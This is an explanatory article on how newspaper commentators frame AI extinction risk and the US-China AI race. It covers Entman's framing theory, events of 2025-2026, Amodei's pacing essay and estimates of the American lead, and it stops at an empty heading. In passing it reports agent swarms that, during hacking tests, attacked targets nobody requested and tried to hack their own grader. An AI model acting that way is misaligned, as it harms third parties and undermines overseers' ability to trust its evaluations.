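# How newspaper commentators write about AI risk and US-China AI competition

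## Opinion pages, framing and the events of 2025 and 2026

Newspapers publish opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) separately from news, and since early 2025 much of that opinion has addressed two questions. One is whether advanced AI could escape human control and do enormous harm, possibly killing everyone. The other is whether the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, should race or cooperate. Writers who address one question usually have to address the other, because almost any proposal to slow AI down draws the reply that China would continue.

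### Who is speaking on an opinion page

A column is a signed opinion piece by a writer the paper pays to contribute regularly. The paper need not share the writer's views. A staff editorial is unsigned and gives the view of the paper itself. An editorial board writes it, and at most large American papers the board works separately from the reporters. A guest essay is by an outsider, often a politician or an executive. American papers used to call it an op-ed because it ran opposite the editorial page.

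Readers can easily mistake a guest essay for a newspaper's own opinion, and on AI the mistake matters. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) was a guest essay, though at a glance it looks like the paper's own advice to an incoming president. One of its two writers was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The essay called for strong limits on selling chips to China, where Anthropic has competitors. That interest does not make the essay wrong, but a reader would want to know about it. Unsigned editorials need the same care. The Global Times ran one against Amodei in September 2026, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. The Chinese Communist Party controls the Global Times, so the party is ultimately the institution behind that opinion.

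Syndication spreads a column well beyond the paper that first ran it. That paper, or an agency, sells reprint rights to other papers, whose editors choose which columns to run, trim them and usually write their own headlines. Project Syndicate, based in Prague, distributes guest essays this way in many languages. The same argument can therefore appear in several countries under different titles and dates, and anyone counting articles may count one opinion many times. News agencies spread reporting in the same way. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* was a report from the French agency AFP, and a Singapore broadcaster ran a story under the same headline.

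### Framing

The usual way to sort such writing comes from Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication. In *Framing* (1993), Entman complained that researchers used the word too loosely, and he proposed a definition. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy.

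An invented example is "Beijing's AI spending spree threatens to hand the future to a dictatorship, and Washington should stop selling it chips." The problem it describes is that control of the future may pass to China, and the cause is Beijing's spending. The words "spree" and "dictatorship" express a judgement that a reader can accept without noticing. The remedy is to stop selling China chips.

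A columnist could keep the one checkable fact, that Beijing spends heavily on AI, and argue instead that this spending, like Washington's, is hurrying both countries toward machines that nobody can control, and that the two governments should agree on a limit. In this second version, the problem is loss of control, the cause is the rivalry itself, both governments are to blame, and the remedy is a treaty. Entman put as much weight on what a frame leaves out as on what it includes, and here the first version omits American spending while the second omits what kind of state China is.

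A text need not perform all four functions. A columnist may only name a danger, or may propose a remedy without saying what problem it addresses. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the moral judgement was that they were godless aggressors, and US support for the other side was the remedy. When the Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook", it was complaining about framing in nearly Entman's sense of the term.

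The way a number is presented can also frame an issue. Entman drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the wording counted lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain. When it counted deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, in which 400 would die. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years, then restates it as an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival and asks how to improve those odds.

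Sorting opinion columns by problem, cause, judgement and remedy shows where two writers disagree, but readers have to check the premises to know which writer is right.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. This definition is vague enough that companies can claim to have met it. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, mentions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told journalists around the start of September 2026 that its latest model was AGI. Two columnists who disagree about whether AGI is near may only be defining it differently.

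Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some definitions also assume that it can't be made safe. Senator Bernie Sanders, in a post that appears in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*, described it as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "beyond our control".

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Some writers use the phrase only for AI that improves itself with no human help. Others, including Amodei, use it for a process that has already begun, with people still involved. It matters to the China debate because a small lead might grow quickly once this cycle is running. Commentators can use that prospect equally well to argue for hurrying or for stopping.

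Export controls are US limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Biden administration announced the chip controls in 2022, a few months after Congress passed a law to build up chip-making at home (Phenomenal World, 2025). The case for them rests on the claim that China is short of computing power. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that energy, talent and computing power decide the contest, and that China meaningfully lags only in the last. The size of that lag is less clear than columnists tend to suggest. The Korea Times article gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly sixteen to one.

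### What the columns react to

- January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people had heard of, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. It claimed to have spent only about $6 million on training, and the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.
- July 2025. The White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- Spring 2026. AI models with strong cyberattack abilities appeared, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos. 80,000 Hours calls it the first model to raise serious national security concerns.
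- May 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing and discussed AI.
- July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests of its own.
- 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public.
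- 12 September 2026. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier".
- September 2026. Trump and Xi met again, in Washington. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* had given the date as 24 September.
- November 2026. The two presidents discussed AI once more, in Shenzhen.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 partly for its reputation on safety. He still thought its efforts were sincere when he left, but he complained that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

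In the thread announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He rejected the argument that a laboratory must press on because its competitors will. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He also wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", anticipating the most common reply. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), answered that Coxon was right. In his answer, reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic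 did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Little of this was new. Hinton left Google over similar fears in 2023, and others had since left OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Coxon's first post had 170 million views within a week, and Smith admits he doesn't know why. His guesses include the Hugging Face attack and an AI solution to a famous mathematics problem that same week. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun instead argues that public anger about data centres, which had been building all summer, combined with the safety researchers' warnings. The two accounts are compatible, and the evidence for each is mostly timing. The subject had clearly spread beyond the specialist press. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania dates the change to when he saw Coxon on Fox and CNN.

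### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Most later columns respond to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Amodei published four days after Coxon's post. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Some newspapers reported this second reason unclearly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called the attack an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment",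 although Hugging Face was the victim.

Pacing, in the essay, means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Training continues. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong. Current models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

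1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and laptops, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims. Bank supervision offers a precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, since competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products.
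3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with narrow matters such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. Amodei thinks a full global pause unlikely, because verifying it would be so hard.

Amodei writes that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pass them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage in which he calls this a grave danger, because the Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were avoiding and, even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. Amodei therefore asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to act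 against smuggling and the theft of models. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, a practice called distillation.

Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at six or seven months. On its face, then, his condition permits much less slowing than his essay says would help, unless the lead grows or China slows as well. That is presumably why the essay includes the chip controls and the third step. According to the ChinaTalk article, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese laboratories advance partly by copying American ones and would have less to copy. Amodei also does not say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington that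 question and got no clear answer.

In Entman's terms, the essay contains two frames. In one, the problem is AI that outruns human control, the cause is a commercial race, and the remedy is to slow down together. In the other, the problem is a Chinese lead and the remedy is to stay ahead. The second frame is much older in Amodei's writing. The Wall Street Journal essay had argued for chip controls twenty months earlier. After DeepSeek's release, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called these controls more important than before, and in May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 that depended on whether Washington tightened the controls. Amodei's public support for pacing was more recent. In July 2026 he signed an open letter in which more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to back ways to "deliberately pace" AI development.

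Endorsements came within a day or so, most of them short. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This was much less than Amodei had asked for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister and an adviser to Anthropic, was unusual in addressing the China condition, a trade-off he said "has to be faced honestly". Sanders thought the plan too weak and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. China's commerce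 ministry objected to the chip measures. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the idea that the industry should police itself.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists these as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

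## The argument that the United States must win an AI race with China

Amodei's essay allowed American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China permits. For some columnists even that concedes too much. On 17 September 2026, five days after the essay appeared, the conservative columnist Marc Thiessen made their case in The Washington Post. It runs like this:

1. Better AI helps to build better AI.
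2. A country that loses the lead therefore can't win it back.
3. So if the United States freezes development, it hands the advantage to Beijing.

Thiessen relies mainly on Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a company that makes autonomous weapons. Brose knows a great deal about how armed forces use software, but Anduril benefits when Washington sees AI as an arms race. Whether being ahead in AI helps a country get further ahead is also mostly a question about AI research, on which a weapons maker has no special authority.

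Amodei would not dispute the first step, which is one of his own reasons for slowing down. It is also hard to dispute that a country that pauses loses ground to one that doesn't. The argument depends on the claim between these two, that lost ground can never be regained. If it could be, a freeze would mean giving up some months of advantage, which might be worth it for safety, rather than possibly losing the race altogether.

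The argument also assumes that China would keep developing AI if the United States slowed down. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) states this assumption openly in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, writing that the government may be tempted to slow AI development but America's enemies won't. Amodei also asked for less than a freeze, since the training of new models continues under pacing.

### What other writers add

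The claim about lost ground is older than Amodei's essay. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* warned that "Falling behind may mean never catching up." It compares the contest to a relay in which every stage is faster than the last, so each American delay puts the adversary further ahead. It predicts that the contest will affect Americans more than the nuclear arms race or the space race did, and argues that the United States should move faster. The piece also warns that AI can easily get out of control, but it treats caution as something for normal times, which it says have ended because Xi is "building a superweapon".

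In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the British site UnHerd, Elliot Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. One way to win is to make the open-weight model (a model that anyone can download and modify) that everybody else builds on, and another is to reach superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, and that slowing down would be a strategic error. Inspections in the laboratory, tests before release and recalls of faulty models all depend on somebody staying in charge of the model, and nobody is in charge of a model that anyone can download. According to Leavy, China already leads in open-weight models. Users downloaded the Chinese Qwen models three billion times in six months, and developing countries are coming to rely on Chinese software.

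Owning the ecosystem is an ordinary commercial advantage that companies win and lose, and it has little to do with self-improving AI. Leavy's two ways of winning also conflict. If an American company published its best model, Chinese laboratories could download it the same day, and the American lead in the race to superintelligence would shrink.

The Hindustan Times' July 2026 opinion essay *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* proposes a partial solution, which is to build the world's most capable open-weight model in America and remove its dangerous abilities before release. The essay also offers some evidence that American restraint helps China. In June the Trump administration made Anthropic temporarily switch off its Fable 5 model. Developers who lost access moved to a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at a sixth of the price.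 Restraint can therefore send customers to China, but switching off Fable 5 did not make GLM-5.2 more capable, and the race argument is about capability, which is supposed to compound.

The historian Hal Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, argues from great-power history that whichever power leads in the most important technologies of its time usually gets to write the rules as well. Brands thinks America leads, but precariously, because Trump is gutting policies that might hold Beijing back. Leavy, by contrast, objects to slowing America down. Brands's argument claims less than Thiessen's and is therefore easier to defend, because it could be true even if every lead in AI turned out to be temporary.

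### Whether a lead lasts

Whether a country that falls behind in AI can catch up depends on how AI capability grows. A simple numerical model can illustrate the possibilities, but its figures are invented, and it treats capability as a single number, which it isn't.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and its capability, C, is now doubling every six months. Suppose also that C grows at the rate kCᵖ, where k is a constant.

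If p is 1, growth is proportional to capability. Doublings keep taking six months, and the leader stays 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as capable as the follower. If p is 2, growth is faster than proportional, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then about six weeks. (The formula reaches infinity after a year, which only means that it stops applying before then.)

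If China is the follower, it may copy the leader and so reduce its remaining lag by, say, a tenth every month. Or it may have fewer chips, so that its capability doubles only every eight months, say.

| Assumption | Leader's capability ÷ follower's, today | The same, after 11 months | Follower's lag after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 months |
| Faster than proportional | 1.3 | 5.0 | 4 months |
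| Proportional, and the follower copies | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 months |
| Proportional, and the follower has fewer chips | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.8 months |

With simple proportional growth, the follower stays equally far behind the leader. China has been in roughly that position for several years and still has its army and AI industry.

Thiessen's argument holds only if growth is faster than proportional and there is little copying. Under those conditions the leader does pull further ahead, but the follower stays four months behind because it moves along the same curve. An estimate of the American lead in months therefore can't show, on its own, whether the lead is compounding. The follower also gets everything the leader had, four months later, unless the leader uses those months to stop it.

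So the argument that a lead would be permanent needs a further premise about what the winner does with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", and an article from the Lowy Institute traces the term to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence might, for example, cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattacks, or keep improving itself until rivals could not catch up with its owner's science. The article's writer, who studies China's technology, is sceptical. Bauschard similarly asks Amodei how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also count.

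The claim that nobody can recover a lost lead is also awkward for the race argument, because the United States is ahead. If the claim is true, China can't catch up unless an American freeze lasts longer than the American lead. With proportional growth and no copying, a three-month freeze would leave the United States one month ahead in the example, while a year's freeze would put China eight months ahead, with about 2.5 times America's capability. The real loss would be somewhat smaller because, as ChinaTalk points out, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. If growth is about to become explosive, even a freeze of a few months might be too long. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long freeze just before explosive growth than against a short slowdown at some other time, and most of the dispute ought to be about how long the lead is and how soon explosive growth will begin.

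### How large the American lead is

Analysts who give the US lead in months usually take the best Chinese model and count how many months earlier an American model first did as well. Because models are released one at a time, this estimate changes in jumps. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the scale of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), though K3 had not changed. A columnist could have cited the same model in July as evidence that China had nearly caught up and in September as evidence that it was falling behind.

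These estimates compare the two countries, or a leading Chinese model with the American frontier:

- *Seven months on average since 2023, and never less than four or more than fourteen.* Epoch AI, a research group, compares the best models of each country on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The data run to the end of 2025.
- *About eight months.* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, as described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
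- *Four to six months on public tests, eight to ten on private ones.* Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, made this comparison shortly before GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. It appears in the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.
- *At least four months and probably six.* This is Mowshowitz's personal estimate for Kimi K3, writing as thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*.

Tveit Ihle's comparison explains some of the spread. The questions in public tests are published, and Chinese laboratories seem to "teach to the test", perhaps unintentionally. Private tests are harder to prepare for, so they probably give a better estimate. A company's choice of tests can also make its model look better than it is. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 results Moonshot published for K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude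 Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but the stronger Fable 5 on only 12.

Other figures in the same debate compare open-weight models with closed ones, which their makers keep on their own computers. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a general lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

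The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States, though the two are easy to confuse because the best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. OpenAI has published open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. If Alibaba's closed models improved, China would gain on the United States while the open-closed gap stayed the same. A better open model from an American company would shrink that gap without China gaining anything.

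The Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* mistakenly makes a figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sound like a measurement of China. An opinion article in Mint, an Indian business paper, correctly describes the figure, 4.4 months, as the gap between top closed American models and the best open-weight ones, "many of them Chinese".

Some claims concern differences in scores, not months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 declared the performance gap between the two countries "effectively closed", and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports the underlying figure, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's top model in March. Whether that is a large lead depends on how hard the last few points are to gain. In June Elon Musk expected China to match "the current frontier" by early 2027, which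 would still leave it seven months or more behind, about the average lag Epoch found.

Based on the combined country figures, Chinese models seem to have been six to eight months behind American ones in general capability up to the summer of 2026, and further behind on tests that Chinese companies hadn't seen. The gap may grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects it to reach up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

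### Whether the lead is compounding

Lags in months can't settle this, so it helps to look at how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year on its index, since September 2024, when the first models that reason through a problem before answering appeared. If each point represents the same percentage gain in capability, a straight line means proportional growth, which is not the kind of growth Thiessen's argument needs. That assumption may well not hold, because whoever designs an index also chooses its scale.

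Epoch's figures for 2026 suggest that the closed frontier was advancing faster than 14 points a year. Open models lagged by an average of four months, which was worth eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months, so gaining them in four requires a pace of about 24 points a year. At the end of 2025, the leading American model scored 154 on the index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a gap of nine points. The gap in capability may therefore have barely changed while the gap in months shrank. Mowshowitz similarly says that K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now". This is rough arithmetic on averages, and it mixes a comparison of countries with one of open and closed models, but it is a reason to distrust headlines that take a shorter lag in months to mean that China is closing in.

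This evidence partly supports the race argument. Progress seems to have sped up, as would be expected if AI were helping to improve itself. But if faster-than-proportional growth were helping the leader pull away, the gap in points should have widened, and there is little sign of that yet, possibly because the others copy the leader.

The White House alleged in July that Moonshot had used Fable's responses to help train K3, which China denies. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) contains the broader complaint that Chinese open-weight models undermine American investment by theft as well as by ordinary competition. Writers who want America to win reasonably cite these allegations to call for better protection. But the allegations also conflict with the claim that a lost lead can't be recovered, because if copying works, it could help a country that has fallen behind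 catch up.

Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and American firms such as Airbnb and Coinbase already run them. An American laboratory that fell behind could study them too. For now, this rebuts the possible defense that AI advances leak in only one direction because American companies keep their best models closed. But a Chinese company with a real lead might stop publishing, and China's commerce ministry has reportedly considered limiting foreign downloads.

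Copying may also work less well for some abilities than for others. In July, British and American government testers gave K3 a set of hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed well below the newest American models, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If so, copying erodes America's lead least in one of the areas where a government would most want to keep it, which supports the argument for racing more than any average across abilities does.

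China's shortage of chips could also widen the gap without self-improvement, as in the last row of the table. Anthropic relies on this point in its scenarios for 2028. It calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies are well ahead in it, though it concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on the intelligence of their models. It concludes that Washington shouldn't make it easier for China to catch up. Someone can hold that view without believing that the country in second place will stay there permanently.

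### The nuclear comparison

Commentators who make this argument compare AI to nuclear weapons to stress how much is at stake and to show that treaties fail. The Washington Examiner piece stresses the stakes by ranking AI above the nuclear race. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties fail, in reply to proposals for an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had the bomb when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired it since. The article argues that the states that stayed out mostly did so because America promised to defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Koreans now favour building one for similar reasons. The article concludes that American power limited the spread of nuclear weapons, so America should keep that power.

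The count of four is weaker evidence against the treaty than it looks, because it should be compared with the number of states that would have built the bomb without the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have it by the 1970s. The Free Beacon is probably right that alliances account for much of the difference, but American alliances and the treaty operated together, so history doesn't show what either would have achieved alone.

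The bigger difficulty is that nuclear history counts against the idea of a permanent lead. The United States won the race to build the atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. The American monopoly helped end one war but did not bring lasting, unchallenged American rule. Anyone who uses the bomb as a model for AI should expect the winner to dominate only briefly before rivals catch up.

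Both sides can start from a comparison with the Cold War, which included an arms race as well as arms control treaties. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which side is right. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, calls for the strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. An article in The Cipher Brief also treats the arms control agreements as the precedent to follow, rather than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

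ChinaTalk's *AI Race* defends competing more carefully, without comparing AI to the bomb, and concludes that America needs to get transformative AI first. It separates races with a finish line from "indefinite" ones, in which relative position matters throughout and a loser can recover. The European arms races before the world wars were indefinite, since Germany suffered a crushing defeat and tried again a generation later. An editor's note adds that navies misjudged which vessels would matter. They invested too little in submarines before the First World War, and in the Second many were shocked by how much more aircraft carriers mattered than battleships.

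### Alexander's objection and the exception for self-improving AI

Scott Alexander doubts that "race" is the right word for most technologies. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a Biden-era post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he writes that Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race, and got rich, but Edison's descendants do not rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. He adds that the United States has no policy of beating China at cars for fear that American tanks will be worse.

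Alexander compares most AI to the stealth bomber rather than to nuclear weapons, which a country either had or didn't have. When America built the stealth bomber, its rivals had somewhat worse planes, and a country two years behind in AI likewise has somewhat worse AI.

Alexander allows one exception, the one Thiessen relies on. If AI reaches a threshold at which it improves itself almost without limit, a country six months behind could be hopelessly outclassed overnight. Alexander thinks that race would be worth winning, but that the AI would be nearly impossible to control, because engineers could not correct it at one level before it had jumped far beyond it. He complains that "a lot of people want to have it both ways", treating AI as ordinary technology when someone raises safety and as a winner-takes-all contest when someone proposes a delay.

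*America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race*, a Gingrich 360 piece from the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, illustrates one half of this dilemma. It likens AI to electrification and the internet, then warns that leadership will decide AI's direction for a century. By Alexander's reasoning, the comparison to electricity is a reason to worry less about the race. The Washington Examiner writer avoids this inconsistency by admitting that AI is dangerous, but then faces the other half of the dilemma. If the technology can easily escape control, winning the race may mean being the first to lose control of it. Bauschard similarly asks Amodei why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, we should assume that the United States will still be in charge of it.

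The dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out a middle case that looks more likely in 2026 than it did when Alexander wrote. AI could speed up its own development over months or years, slowly enough for engineers to test each generation but fast enough that a six-month lead would matter far more than it used to. Alexander was sceptical of explosive growth partly because computing power often limits progress, and that limit would produce something like this middle case.

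Alexander also argues that even if someone did win outright, it might matter less who it was. He reasons that unlimited wealth would leave little to fight over, and that Xi would have no reason to put people in camps because nobody could threaten him. This is the weakest part of the post, though a reader can reject it and still accept the rest. Rulers persecute people for reasons other than fear of revolt, and Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on the winner not being "actively a sadist".

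*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, takes the competition more seriously. Alexander describes China's plan as "fast follow", which means catching up on chips over time while staying close behind the best models and winning on applications, where its factories and its power to override objections give it an edge. This plan doesn't require China to take the lead, so an American sprint to stay seven months ahead would do little to counter it.

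The easiest version of the argument to defend is a smaller claim, which Alexander grants in passing, that an ordinary technological lead can still change the outcome of a war that comes at a bad time. A government could reasonably want to stay ahead in cyberattack and cyberdefence for that reason alone. It would then have to decide how much of its lead it could give up for safety, which might be several months.

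## The argument that there is no single race

The race argument assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal, which many commentators deny. They argue that American companies are trying to build AGI, while China mostly wants cheap, adequate AI in as many factories, phones and hospitals as possible. The question of who is winning then has at least two answers, because the United States leads in the most capable models while China may lead in putting AI to use.

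The argument spread quickly. The New York Times published a version on 19 August 2025, and The Wall Street Journal (2025) ran an article about China's different vision for AI eleven days later. In January 2026, Babic and Wong (2026) criticised the competitive framing of AI in Fortune, and Foreign Affairs published *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which says the two countries are "not converging on the same path to AI leadership".

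### Chan's interview with Douthat

In May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Kyle Chan argued at length that there is no single AI race. Chan studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He was speaking to Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at The New York Times, on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026).

Chan described American companies as betting on "some kind of almost machine god". He said China is running several races at once. Its companies try to keep pace with American models, but they also try to make models smaller and cheaper, spread them by giving them away, and build them into machines, above all robots. The interest in robots is partly demographic. China's workforce peaked more than a decade ago, and young people avoid factory jobs even though youth unemployment is close to 17 percent, so the government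 hopes that robots will keep the factories running.

Chan's evidence about intentions matters more than a list of applications, because people in Beijing could want both those applications and AGI. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip in return for a 25 percent fee. The H200 was better than the chips Washington had previously allowed, and Chinese AI companies badly wanted it. According to Chan, Beijing turned the offer down because it wants China to make its own chips. A country racing to build AGI would have bought as many H200s as it could before Washington changed its mind. Chan also doubts that China could hide a crash programme, because the United States would notice so many chips and so much electricity being used in one place.

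The refusal is good evidence against a Chinese sprint in 2026. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing wants in ten years, since a government preparing for a long contest over AGI would also want chips that Washington can't cut off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that Washington keeps loosening its chip controls, so it hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either.

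Douthat asked whether China's strategy was just a response to its lack of the best chips, since a company that can't buy them will naturally take an interest in efficiency. Chan thinks the difference goes deeper, and that Beijing would follow the same strategy, only faster, if it had unlimited American chips. He presented this as a guess, and it would be hard to test while the export controls last.

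Douthat then argued the hawk's side, that even a few months' lead over an authoritarian government could matter enormously if superintelligence is only two to six years away. Chan answered that nobody can know the timeline. When Douthat added that China's existing strategy already includes cyber warfare, Chan agreed. He thinks people exaggerate the danger of a Chinese AGI but have underestimated cyberattacks and biological weapons, so he would keep the current export controls. He also wants America to have the best models. The episode's title doesn't reflect these views. Chan objects to the race argument mainly because he thinks fear of Chinese AGI has made American policy reckless. He thinks the country can compete with safeguards, while "wearing a seatbelt".

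The hawk's objection has some force even if Chan is right about Beijing. Douthat pictured China as driving in America's slipstream. If Chinese companies keep following American ones as closely as they have so far, they will probably reach AGI soon after them, whether or not anyone in Beijing asked for it.

Chan's account does give a reason to worry less about being overtaken. If China is trying only to follow the United States, and not to pass it, an American slowdown is less risky. But that depends on what Chinese AI companies want as well as on what the Chinese government wants.

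### A different race to lose

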